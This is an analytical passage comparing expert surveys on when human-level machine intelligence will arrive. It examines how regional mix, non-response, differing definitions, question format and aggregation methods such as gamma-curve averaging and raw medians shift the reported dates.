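The largest known difference among conference authors is regional. In ESPAI 2016, researchers with first degrees from Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years to HLMI, while those with first degrees from North America gave 74 years. The gap was similar for the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years). Grace and colleagues used the place of a person's first degree as a stand-in for country of origin, and many of the Asian-educated respondents were working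 elsewhere. In a regression that controlled for gender, citations, seniority and question format, the forecast for the North American-educated group was still nearly three times as long.

In all three ESPAI rounds, researchers educated in Asia expected HLMI earlier than other researchers did. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found a gap of 11 years between the Asian-educated group and everyone else combined. The 44-year gap in 2016 isn't directly comparable because it left out Europeans, whose forecasts fell in between.

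A gap this large means that the make-up of the sample can change the group's date. Suppose that every Asian-educated researcher has a forecast with a median of 30 years, every North American-educated one has a median of 74 years, and both think the yearly chance of HLMI is constant. If w is the Asian-educated share, the average of their curves reaches 50% after t years, where

w × 2^(−t/30) + (1 − w) × 2^(−t/74) = 1/2

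With equal numbers of each, t is about 46 years. If the Asian-educated share rises to 70%, t falls to 38 years, and if it drops to 30%, t rises to 55. The group's forecast moves by eight or nine years even though no individual's forecast has changed.

The actual regional mix changed much less. Among respondents whose region was known, about 33% in the 2016 survey had studied in Asia, compared with about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question in the 2023 survey. In the example above, a six-point rise from an equal split shortens the forecast by two or three years. The actual forecast fell from 45 years to 24 over the same period, so regional mix probably accounted for a small part of the change.

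Region also affects the comparison with the TOP100 group, since Müller and Bostrom say the United States was strongly represented in it. If American researchers already gave later dates in 2013, a group with the same regional mix as ESPAI would probably have named a year before 2050. Correcting for region would then increase the difference between the 2013 and 2016 results.

### People who didn't reply

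Most people invited to these surveys didn't answer. The ESPAI response rates were 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and larger invitation lists tended to get lower rates, with about 10% expected for lists of more than 20,000 people. The ESPAI rates are therefore normal, but the results could still be biased. In 2023, 85% of the people invited didn't reply, so the true median for the whole group depends mainly on opinions the survey didn't record.

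The ESPAI team tried to keep people's views from affecting whether they took part by paying respondents and keeping the invitations vague. In 2023 they offered $50 after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate substantially. However, the invitations linked to earlier rounds, so recipients could still find out what the survey was about.

The team also compared respondents with random samples of people who hadn't replied. In 2016, respondents had fewer citations on average (2,741 against 4,528) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1), but a similar regional mix. Since citations and seniority didn't predict forecasts, those differences probably had little effect on the forecast date.

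In 2023, the share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents. People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee. People educated in Asia gave earlier dates, so if people in Asia shared that view, their lower response rate may have made the forecast slightly late. Grace and colleagues found no sign of a strong bias, and only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. These checks make it unlikely that enthusiasts dominated the sample, but they can't rule out that respondents and non-respondents with the same career, region and citation record held different opinions.

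Müller and Bostrom's recruitment gave people more reason to accept or decline based on their views. Their letter to the TOP100 group mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, and people who thought the subject foolish could easily decline. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire".

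To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom sent personal emails urging 28 non-respondents from the PT-AI and TOP100 groups to reply, and three did. The two from TOP100 gave dates averaging 25 years before their group's median, and the one from PT-AI gave a date 55 years after that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the idea that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but three replies are too few to be sure.

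A constant bias does little harm to a comparison over time because it affects every survey in the same way. The ESPAI rounds had similar response rates and recruitment, so much of any bias should cancel out between them. It may not cancel out between the 2013 and 2016 surveys, because both the invitations and the people sending them changed. If sceptics avoided the earlier survey more often, the 2013 date was too early and part of the later move toward 2060 came from the change in recruitment.

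The 2023 round also covered more publication venues than the earlier two rounds. Grace and colleagues compared 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only at the other venues, and the two groups' 50% dates for HLMI differed by about three months. The wider sample therefore can't explain why the 2023 round's date was 13 years earlier than the 2022 round's.

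## What the respondents were asked to date

The surveys before and after 2016 differed in both wording and respondents. They defined human-level AI differently, and respondents gave a year in some surveys and a probability in others. Such differences can move the median date by a decade or more, even among people with the same expectations.

### The definitions

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to a hypothetical system that can do all office work, including bookkeeping, programming and legal drafting, better and more cheaply than any employee. It has no body, so it can't cook a meal, wire a house or nurse a patient.

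| Survey | What machines must do | Standard | Must they be cheaper? | Does the office system count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 | Pass a Turing test | Passing as a person in conversation | No | Probably |
| Müller–Bostrom | Most human professions | A typical human | No | Depends on the meaning of "most" |
| ESPAI (HLMI) | Every task | Human workers | Yes | No |
| ESPAI (FAOL) | Every occupation | Human workers | Yes | No |
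| Zhang and colleagues | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | The median person paid to do the task in 2019 | No | Almost certainly not |

The AGI-09 team didn't specify which version of the Turing test they meant. When participants asked, the team encouraged them to think of a one-hour conversation, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute one with tricks, according to AI Impacts. The office system would probably pass, since office work involves a lot of conversation. But one participant argued that a machine would have to hide its superior abilities to pass as a person, so a system could do Nobel-quality science and still fail. Most participants thought that general AI would probably not need robotics, as Goertzel and colleagues report.

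Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as AI that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Whether the office system qualifies depends on how we count, because it might cover most of the professions on a list but not the ones that most people work in, or the reverse. They later wrote that it might have been better to specify which they meant. They also thought that a machine meeting their definition could very likely pass a Turing test, which would make their target at least as hard as AGI-09's.

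The ESPAI definition leaves less room for interpretation. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The office system does not qualify because it cannot do physical tasks. Respondents had to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what employers would adopt.

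Zhang and colleagues took their tasks from O*NET, a widely used database of tasks that current occupations require. Their target leaves out the hardest tenth of the tasks and doesn't require machines to be cheaper. The office system would still not meet this target, because physical work surely makes up more than a tenth of a list that covers every kind of occupation.

Two people with identical expectations could give dates decades apart if one were asked about the Turing test and the other about ESPAI's HLMI, because software might be able to replace office workers decades before robots can replace plumbers.

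### How the question was passed on

The surveys resemble each other partly because each team borrowed from earlier ones. Baum writes in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page* that the AGI-09 team adapted its questionnaire from several earlier expert surveys outside AI, in particular a 2006 survey that asked climate scientists about the effects of aerosols. The AGI-09 questionnaire asked for a best estimate and for dates at four levels of confidence (10%, 25%, 75% and 90%).

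In 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Müller and Bostrom used the same three probabilities but asked respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption".

The ESPAI team adopted both the question and the assumption. Grace and colleagues consulted all the previous surveys of AI experts that they knew of and based their definition on Müller and Bostrom's. AI Impacts describes the 2016 question as much like the earlier one, with a refined definition. It says the team changed the definition partly because they worried people had taken the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance.

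The 2022 and 2023 rounds closely followed the 2016 wording, including an error. Respondents who gave probabilities were meant to give them for 10, 20 and 50 years, but the HLMI question said 40 instead of 50. Grace and colleagues kept the error so that the rounds would stay comparable.

This borrowing makes the surveys easier to compare, but they also share any bias built into the question. For instance, the assumption about science makes nearly all the dates conditional. Someone who gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050 if science continues undisturbed, but also sees a 20% chance of a war or collapse that would prevent it, gives only a 40% chance overall.

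Müller and Bostrom's survey opened with a question about research approaches, which the ESPAI team didn't keep. Of its 17 options, respondents most often chose cognitive science (48%), integrated cognitive architectures (42%), algorithms drawn from neuroscience (42%) and artificial neural networks (40%). Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between these choices and the dates respondents gave.

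We can't tell whether the opening question affected the dates, because everyone saw it. It could have made HLMI seem closer by getting respondents to think about promising methods, or further away by getting them to think about what those methods lack. Nearly 18% of respondents answered it by ticking "no method will ever contribute to this aim", but only 4% ticked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI. Many of those who rejected every method must therefore have given a date anyway or skipped the question about dates.

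### What a stricter target should do to the date

If every machine that meets a strict target also meets an easier one, the easier target can't be reached later. For any year t, the probabilities must therefore satisfy

F_easy(t) ≥ F_strict(t)

The curve for the easier target reaches 50% first, or at the same time, so its median date can't be later. Let d be the number of years that the stricter definition adds to a forecaster's median date. When a later survey uses the stricter definition, the real change in expectations is

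change in expectations = change in the median date − d

Similar dates for different targets could hide a shift toward shorter timelines. The TOP100 group gave 2050 for Müller and Bostrom's target, and ESPAI 2023 respondents gave 2047 for a stricter one. If respondents expected the stricter target to be met ten years after the looser one, 2047 would correspond to 2037 for Müller and Bostrom's target, 13 years earlier than the TOP100 date. The raw median of 2056 from ESPAI 2016 is six years later than the TOP100 date, but with the same ten-year gap it would correspond to 2046, four years earlier.

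ESPAI's target is looser in one respect, although the argument assumes it is stricter in all of them. Müller and Bostrom's definition describes one machine that can do most professions, while ESPAI's allows different machines to do different tasks. A large collection of specialised machines could therefore meet ESPAI's target without any one of them meeting the earlier definition. This difference matters little if people could link those machines into a single system.

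A more serious difficulty is that respondents may barely notice how strict a definition is. Zhang and colleagues asked about an easier target than ESPAI 2016 did, but their respondents gave 2060, compared with 2058 in ESPAI 2016. If expectations hadn't changed between the surveys, the easier target should have produced an earlier date, or at worst the same one. Walsh's survey suggests the same problem, since his AI experts were given Müller and Bostrom's easier definition but gave the same date as ESPAI 2016. Grace and colleagues called his question "almost identical" to theirs, although they had described the definition he used as less demanding.

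The 2019 result has two other possible explanations. One is that Zhang and colleagues did not ask new respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed. A forecaster who thinks the yearly chance of HLMI is constant might put the median 41 years away under that assumption. If they also see a 10% chance of a disruption that would prevent HLMI, their median without the assumption is about 48 years away. Leaving out the assumption could therefore move the median several years later, offsetting that much of the effect of an easier target.

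The other possibility is that researchers had become more pessimistic, and the easier target hid the change. The 49 people who answered in both years saw the strict 2016 definition both times, and their date moved from 2062 to 2076. That was 16 years later than the date given in 2019 for the easier target, as would be expected if a stricter definition leads to later dates. But the two targets were dated by different groups of people, and the change among the 49 could be due to chance.

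The forecasts for narrower achievements suggest that researchers hadn't become more pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues asked again about 18 milestones from 2016, such as writing a bestselling novel, and 13 of the forecast dates moved earlier. They did so even though the new question was stricter, because someone had to achieve the milestone and make it public, while in 2016 it only had to be feasible. But the survey found no significant correlation between people's milestone dates and their HLMI dates, so optimism about the milestones may be weak evidence of optimism about HLMI.

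People give different dates for different targets when they see the targets together. The AGI-09 participants gave median dates of 2030 for matching a third-grade pupil, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. Most later respondents, however, saw only one definition of human-level AI. None of these surveys gave the Müller–Bostrom and ESPAI definitions to random halves of one group, which would have measured d directly. The evidence suggests that d is small, though probably not zero, so the stricter definition is only weak evidence of a hidden shift toward earlier dates.

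The definition also can't fully explain why dates were later in surveys after 2016. Walsh's experts and the TOP100 group used the same definition, and their dates were still 11 years apart.

### Every task and every occupation

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) tested how much wording matters by randomly assigning some respondents a question about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

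| ESPAI round | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years | 10% date for HLMI | 10% date for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2025 | 2036 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 2029 | 2050 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 2027 | 2037 |

Grace and colleagues give the 2016 survey's date for full automation of labor (FAOL) as 2136 in one place and 2138 in another. The later date matches the original paper, which reported 122 years from 2016.

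Respondents put FAOL about 70 to 100 years after HLMI, a gap surprising in both size and direction. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Respondents even put HLMI before the automation of an AI researcher's work. The 2016 raw medians gave a 50% chance of HLMI in 40 years and a 50% chance of automating that job in 50.

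Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. If the two questions describe the same event, the difference is a framing effect, meaning that the way a question is put changes the answer. But respondents may also see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. The questions differed in two other ways that could matter:

- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
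- Before dating FAOL, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to go and dated that too.

The missing assumption can't explain much of the gap between the two forecasts. In 2016, the median probability within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. If one person gave both figures, their probability of FAOL would have to be at least their probability that science continues undisturbed and HLMI then arrives. For that to be as low as 0.01%, they would have to be at least 99.9% sure of a major disruption within 20 years.

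The series of occupations is a more plausible cause. In 2016, the median respondent gave 100 years for the occupation they had named as one of the last to be automated, and then 90 years for all occupations. The two answers are close, which could be a sign of anchoring. It could also be a sensible response, because thinking of the hardest job to automate reminds people of obstacles that "every task" doesn't bring to mind.

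Asking about occupations first doesn't always push the date past 2100. Walsh's experts considered 70 occupations and still gave 2061, but they didn't have to name the last one to be automated. Müller and Bostrom's definition also mentions professions, so mentioning them doesn't seem to be enough to produce very late dates.

As a third approach, the ESPAI team asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extending those rates in a straight line gave a median of 19 years in the 2023 survey, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This gives some support to the HLMI date, but human-level performance in one area is much less than in everything.

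The claim that early and later surveys agree therefore depends on comparing the early dates with those for HLMI. This comparison is reasonable because the HLMI question derives from Müller and Bostrom's. But people from the same conferences gave dates after 2100 for what should be much the same event, so neither the HLMI dates nor these later ones can be treated as a precise record of what researchers believe.

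### Asking for a year or for a probability

A further difference comes from the form of the answer. Fixed-probabilities and fixed-years questions ask about the same curve, so the two random halves of the 2016 ESPAI sample should have given roughly matching answers. AI Impacts reports these raw medians for HLMI:

| Form of question | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% in 15 years | 50% in 40 years | 90% in 100 years |
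| Fixed years | 1% in 10 years | 10% in 20 years | 30% in 40 years |

Respondents who gave years put an even chance of HLMI 40 years away, while those who gave probabilities saw only a 30% chance within 40 years. The second group was mistakenly asked about 40 years instead of 50, so their answers stop well short of an even chance, and any 50% date has to be extrapolated. If the yearly chance stayed at about 1.25%, the level implied by their last two answers, the chance of HLMI would reach 50% after about 67 years, in 2083.

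The effect appeared again in later surveys. In 2023, the combined forecast was 34 years for people who gave probabilities and 17 years for those who gave years. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team again split respondents evenly between the two forms. The gap was also 17 years in 2022. The form of the question therefore changed the forecast by more than the 13 years by which the overall date dropped between the two surveys.

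Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019. They describe the timelines of people who gave years as 57% shorter, but their regression coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale, so the timelines were about 43% shorter. That is still a large difference between two logically equivalent forms of the question.

Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research, so they gave both forms equal weight in the combined forecast. That is reasonable for a single survey, but it makes ESPAI's headline dates a poor match for Müller and Bostrom's, which came only from fixed-probabilities questions. Using the same form throughout gives a different comparison:

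| Fixed-probabilities answers only | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| TOP100, 2013 | 2050 | 37 |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2056 | 40 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 2051 | 29 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2040 | 17 |

When the surveys are compared on the same form of question, the ESPAI 2022 date is one year later than the TOP100 date, instead of ten, and the ESPAI 2023 date is ten years earlier, instead of three. Adding the fixed-years question could therefore account for most of the apparent move from 2050 to 2060 between 2013 and 2022. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2013 and 2016 dates are raw medians, while the 2022 and 2023 dates come from averaging fitted curves.

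## How individual answers became one date

The teams behind these surveys have used three procedures to turn individual answers, which can range from a few years to thousands, into one date. The same answers can give dates several years apart under different procedures, so some of the gap between the early and later surveys may come from how the answers were combined.

### The raw median

Müller and Bostrom used the simplest procedure, taking the median, or middle, answer to each of the 10%, 50% and 90% questions. Because they sorted the answers to each question separately, the three medians can come from three different people.

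A raw median ignores how far away the extreme answers are. An answer of 2300 has the same effect as one of 2100, as long as both fall after the median. That is why the pooled Müller–Bostrom median of 2040 is so much earlier than the mean of 2081, even though the mean leaves out everyone who ticked "never".

The procedure works only if everyone named a year for a 50% chance. Half of the ESPAI respondents gave probabilities instead. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must build a full probability curve for each person before they can combine the two kinds of answer.

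### Averaging fitted curves

The ESPAI team builds its mean-of-curves forecast in four steps:

1. Clean the answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues removed sets of answers in which the probability fell as time passed, a mistake that 196 participants made. They also read an answer such as "2033" as ten years.
2. Fit a curve to each person's three points.
3. For every future year, average the heights of all the curves.
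4. Find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

The curves in step 2 are gamma curves, a family that two numbers describe. The scale, θ, stretches the curve along the time axis. The shape, k, sets how spread out the forecast is, with a larger k meaning that the 10% and 90% dates are closer together relative to the median. For a shape of 3, the probability of HLMI within t years is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−x) (1 + x + x²/2), where x = t/θ

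A computer tries different shapes and scales until it finds the pair that minimises the squared gaps between the curve and the person's three probabilities.

Suppose three people, Ann, Ben and Cara, answer a survey in 2020. A gamma curve with a shape of 3 fits each person's answers almost exactly, with a scale of about 11 for Ann, 15 for Ben and 75 for Cara.

| Respondent | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 40 years | Chance within 50 years |
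|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 12 | 30 | 60 | 69% | 82% |
| Ben | 16 | 40 | 80 | 50% | 65% |
| Cara | 82 | 200 | 400 | 2% | 3% |
| Average | | | | 40% | 50% |

The raw median is Ben's answer of 40 years, or 2060. The average of the curves is only 40% in 2060 and doesn't reach 50% until 2070. Cara's curve is still close to zero in 2070, so the average reaches 50% only when Ann's and Ben's curves are well above 50%.

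Averaging can also make the date earlier. If Ann had said 10 years and Cara 100, with the same shape of curve, the raw median would still be 40 years. But the average would reach 50% after 36 years, when Ann's curve is at nearly 100%, Ben's at 43% and Cara's at 7%. The two dates differ because the average depends on how confident people on each side are, not only on the order of their answers.

### Taking the median of the parameters

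Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of gamma curve to each respondent's answers. They then took the median shape and, separately, the median scale, and drew one curve from those two numbers. In the first version of the example, every shape is 3 and the median scale is Ben's, so the forecast is 40 years, the same as the raw median.

This method is weak because it can take the shape from one person and the scale from another. Suppose Ann and Cara kept their 50% answers but were less sure of them, giving each of their curves a shape of 2. The median shape would then be 2 and the median scale about 18, which are the values for Ann's curve. The group forecast would drop from 40 years to 30, even though nobody had changed their 50% answer.

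An example with only three respondents exaggerates the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that, in their 2019 data, averaging the curves gave nearly the same 50% date as taking median parameters. They had planned to average the curves, but switched to median parameters because earlier research suggested that these give more accurate forecasts and are less sensitive to outliers. The median-parameter curve was steeper than the averaged curve, so its 10% date was later and its 90% date was earlier.

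### What happens to "never"

Müller and Bostrom left out answers of "never", while Grace and colleagues counted them as 100 million years and found that the exact number made no difference. In the example, if Cara had answered "never", her curve would stay at zero and the average would reach 50% after 51 years instead of 50. So a very late answer and "never" have almost the same effect on the 50% date, though they can matter much more for the 90% date.

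Zhang and colleagues think their group curve was so steep partly because a gamma curve can't represent "never".

The design of the answer form probably matters more than how analysts later treat "never". Müller and Bostrom's respondents could tick a box for "never", as 28 did at the 90% level, but ESPAI respondents had to type the word into a field meant for a number. Adamczewski reports that the mean answer to the 90% question in 2023 was about 457,000 years. Roughly 860 people answered that form of the question, so at most about four answers could have been 100 million years. The mean for the 50% question was 1,310 years, too low for even one such answer. Researchers may have become less sceptical since 2013, but it's also likely that some who would have ticked a "never" box typed a large number or skipped the question.

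### The effect on real surveys

The 2016 ESPAI answers have gone through all three procedures.

| Procedure | Answers used | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Raw median | Fixed-probabilities only | 2056 |
| Median parameters | Both forms | 2058 |
| Mean of curves | Both forms | 2061 |

AI Impacts gives the raw median as 2057, although 40 years from 2016 is 2056. The forecasts of 2058 and 2061 come from the same two sets of answers, so the choice of procedure moved the date by three years. Unlike the raw median, both forecasts also include the people who answered in the fixed-years form, who tend to give later forecasts.

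For 2023, we can compare raw medians with averaged curves separately for each form of the question.

| Form of question, 2023 | Raw median | Mean of curves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 20 years | 17 years |
| Fixed years | 40 years | 34 years |
| Both | – | 24 years |

Among the fixed-years respondents, the median probability of HLMI within 40 years was 50%, so the table shows 40. Averaging made the forecast earlier for both forms, as in the second version of the example.

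The fixed-years answers also show how much of that change comes from fitting gamma curves. Adamczewski reports that these respondents gave average probabilities of 34.7% within 20 years and 54.6% within 40. A straight line between those points reaches 50% after about 35 years. Averaging therefore accounts for about five of the six years between the raw median and the published figure, and curve fitting for about one.

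Smaller decisions can also change the date. The 2022 survey's 50% date moved from 2059 to 2060 between publications, which Grace and colleagues attribute to small changes in their code and better data cleaning.

Combining the two question forms can also hide differences between the groups that answered them. The combined forecast of the 49 people whom Zhang and colleagues re-surveyed shifted later by 14 years. But among the 27 who gave years, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40, and the mean fell from 453 to 125. The shift to a later date came from the 22 who gave probabilities, whose median estimate of the chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Only the change among those 22 was statistically significant.

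### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski used the 2023 answers to examine each step of the ESPAI procedure. The first problem was that, although most of the gamma curves fit people's answers acceptably, more than 15% fit extremely poorly. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. The poor fits tended to match two of a person's answers and miss the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer.

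This happens because the fitting method squares the gap between each answer and the curve. If a person gives a 90% chance within 150 years and the curve is at 100% by then, the gap is only 0.1, or 0.01 after squaring, even though the two forecasts are very different. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave that 90% answer and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which turned odds of 9 to 1 into about 7,000 to 1.

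Adamczewski tried a measure of fit that penalises such errors more heavily, and then a more flexible family of curves that passes through all three points. Neither changed the group forecast much. He writes that he doesn't fully understand why, but suggests that the acceptable fits, which are the majority, may outweigh the poor ones.

The choice between a mean and a median of the curves matters more. To take the median, Adamczewski lined up everyone's probabilities for a given year and used the middle one. The median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, so it gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. For full automation of labor, this happens because most respondents give probabilities near zero for the early decades while a minority give high ones, which raises the mean. A majority are nearly certain that it will have happened by 2500,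 but the remaining sceptics lower the mean.

Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement on the mean. The mean, though, barely distinguishes a 1% forecast from a 0.1% one. Averaging each with a 10% forecast gives 5.5% and 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds, a prominent alternative, gives 3.2% and 1.0%. But it fails on the ESPAI data because many people answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can pull the whole group's forecast to zero.

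Combining the HLMI and FAOL questions changed the headline date the most. Adamczewski gave the two sets of answers equal weight, although more people had answered the HLMI question.

| Questions, 2023 | Aggregation | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL date of 2110 comes from Adamczewski's table, while Grace and colleagues published 2116.

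Almost all of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from adding the FAOL answers, not from better statistics. When Adamczewski applied the new method to each question separately, the 50% dates were very similar to the published ones. We can also combine the questions without changing the method, by drawing straight lines between the dates in the table and averaging the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. The average reaches 50% in about 2080. Combining the questions is therefore enough to move the date by at least 26 years, and taking a median may have made the combined date slightly earlier.

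The median has a clearer effect on the range. The combined forecast takes 55 years to rise from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for the published HLMI forecast, even though it includes two groups that disagree strongly. Readers could mistake the narrower range for greater agreement among researchers, so Adamczewski recommends also showing the spread of individual answers. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

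There is a good case for combining the questions, since they describe nearly the same event and those who cite the survey tend to report only one. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. But the combined date of 2073 is the wrong figure for a comparison with Müller and Bostrom. Their survey had no question like FAOL, with its series of occupations, so using the combined date would add a difference between the surveys that the HLMI date avoids.

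### The closest like-for-like series

The fairest comparison uses the same form of question and the same procedure throughout, which means raw medians from fixed-probabilities questions.

| Raw medians | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP100, 2013 | 2024 (11 years) | 2050 (37) | 2070 (57) |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2031 (15 years) | 2056 (40) | 2116 (100) |
| ESPAI 2022 | – | About 2054 (32) | – |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2028 (5 years) | 2043 (20) | 2073 (50) |

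The 2022 median is an estimate, because Grace reported that year's fixed-probabilities result as an average of curves, which gave 29 years. In 2023, the raw median was three years longer than the average of curves, and the same gap in 2022 would give 32 years. The answers themselves give a similar estimate. The trimmed average wait fell by 12.5 years from 2022 to 2023, and adding that to the 2023 median of 20 years gives 32.5. The confidence interval for that fall would put the 2022 median between about 28 and 37 years, or 2050 and 2059.

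The early and later surveys are closer in their raw medians than in their published dates. The published dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys are 11 and 10 years later than the TOP100 date, but the raw medians are only 6 and about 4 years later. About half of the apparent shift after 2013 therefore comes from the ESPAI team's second question form and how the team combined the answers.

For 2023, the correction has the opposite effect. The published date of 2047 is three years earlier than the TOP100 date, within the five-year allowance for date stability, but the raw median of 2043 is seven years earlier and falls outside it. So the near match between 2013 and 2023 depends partly on comparing a raw median with an average that includes the later fixed-years answers.

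The 90% dates change the most. Among people who gave years in 2023, the raw median was 2073, only three years after the TOP100 date, while the published forecast gives 2186. In 2016, however, the raw median was already 100 years away, so the procedure for combining answers can't explain that survey's late 90% date.

Even within this series, the surveys differ in their respondents, definitions of HLMI, ways of handling "never" and units. Müller and Bostrom's respondents wrote calendar years, while ESPAI respondents wrote numbers of years. People often round their answers, and a round year such as 2050 is rarely a round number of years away.

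## Whether the remaining agreement could be coincidence

The fairest comparison, between raw medians from the same form of question, puts the TOP100 group's date of 2050 only six years before the 2016 conference authors' date of 2056. The dates could be this close by coincidence, without the two groups having similar expectations. Sampling noise could have pushed the medians together, people comparing surveys could have picked ones that happen to match, or differences between the surveys could have cancelled out.

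### Sampling noise

The median from 29 people is uncertain because another 29 people of the same kind would probably have given a different one. Anyone picked at random is equally likely to give a date before or after the true median of the whole group, so the number of people who give a date before it behaves like the number of heads in 29 coin tosses. Eight or fewer heads come up about 1.2% of the time, as do 21 or more. The true median therefore lies between the ninth and the 21st earliest answers in almost 98% of samples. The 10th to the 20th would cover only about 94%, so the ninth to the 21st is the narrowest symmetric range that reaches 95%.

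How many years this range covers depends on how much respondents disagree. Adamczewski reports that in ESPAI 2023, the middle 70% of fixed-probabilities answers to the 50% question ran from 7 to 50 years, with a median of 20. If the TOP100 answers were spread in the same proportions, on a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), their mean would be about 2071. Müller and Bostrom report a mean of 2072, so the assumption looks reasonable. Under that assumption, the ninth answer would be near 2035 and the 21st near 2074.

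The table applies the same assumption to other surveys. Its last column is a rough estimate, because real answers bunch on round numbers.

| Survey | Answers | Ranks covering at least 95% | Raw median | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 | 21 | 6th to 16th | 2040 | 2026–2064 |
| Winter Intelligence | 35 | 12th to 24th | 2050 | 2037–2070 |
| Müller–Bostrom: AGI | 72 | 28th to 45th | 2040 | 2033–2049 |
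| Müller–Bostrom: TOP100 | 29 | 9th to 21st | 2050 | 2035–2074 |
| ESPAI 2016, fixed probabilities | About 130 | 54th to 77th | 2056 | 2048–2065 |
| ESPAI 2023, fixed probabilities | About 860 | 401st to 460th | 2043 | 2041–2045 |

The TOP100 range is almost 40 years wide, compared with about four years for ESPAI 2023. The TOP100 range includes every 50% date from the later surveys, so its result is compatible with all of them, but also with a true median of 2040, the date the AGI group gave.

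The two medians, 2050 and 2056, are six years apart. If the two populations had the same true median, their sample medians would fall within six years of each other about half the time. If the true medians were ten years apart, noise would produce a match this close about 29% of the time, and if they were 20 years apart, about 8%. The match is therefore fairly good evidence against a 20-year difference but little evidence against a ten-year one.

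These calculations treat the respondents as random draws from a large population. For the 100 people on the TOP100 list alone, the range narrows slightly, to about the 10th to the 20th answer. None of these calculations accounts for the possibility that people who replied think differently from those who didn't.

Noise is a much weaker explanation for the match between 2016 and 2019, because both samples had hundreds of people. When Zhang and colleagues randomly reassigned respondents to the two years, gaps at least as large as the real one appeared about 60% of the time. For the 14-year shift among the 49 people who answered in both years, the figure was about 10%. Since a shift that large among 49 people could be chance, 29 people are too few to establish that nothing changed.

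### The choice of surveys

Most comparisons leave out the early surveys that don't fit, which makes the early dates look more consistent. One omitted survey is the 2006 AI@50 vote, in which 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never". Even without the "never" answers, the median falls after 2056.

This vote may deserve less weight. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites Luke Muehlhauser, who points out that many of the voters were probably college students and that some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness. Answers to another question at the same conference suggest that the wording mattered. About half of the voters on that question expected that within 50 years we would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, and only 21% chose "never". However, Müller and Bostrom note that the participants also included many prominent researchers,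 so the vote shouldn't be dismissed as a student poll.

Bainbridge's 2005 survey, with a median of 2085, doesn't fit either. According to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*, few of the respondents worked in AI. They estimated when computing power and scientific knowledge would allow machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". This may be harder to achieve than a machine that can do most jobs, since a machine could do those jobs without working like a brain.

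The economist Robin Hanson got the latest dates by asking a different question. Starting in 2012, he informally asked AI experts how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the previous 20 years. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* puts the number of experts at about 15. The typical answer was 5% to 10%, and at that pace the rest would take another 180 to 380 years. In *AI Progress Estimate*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and might take many centuries.

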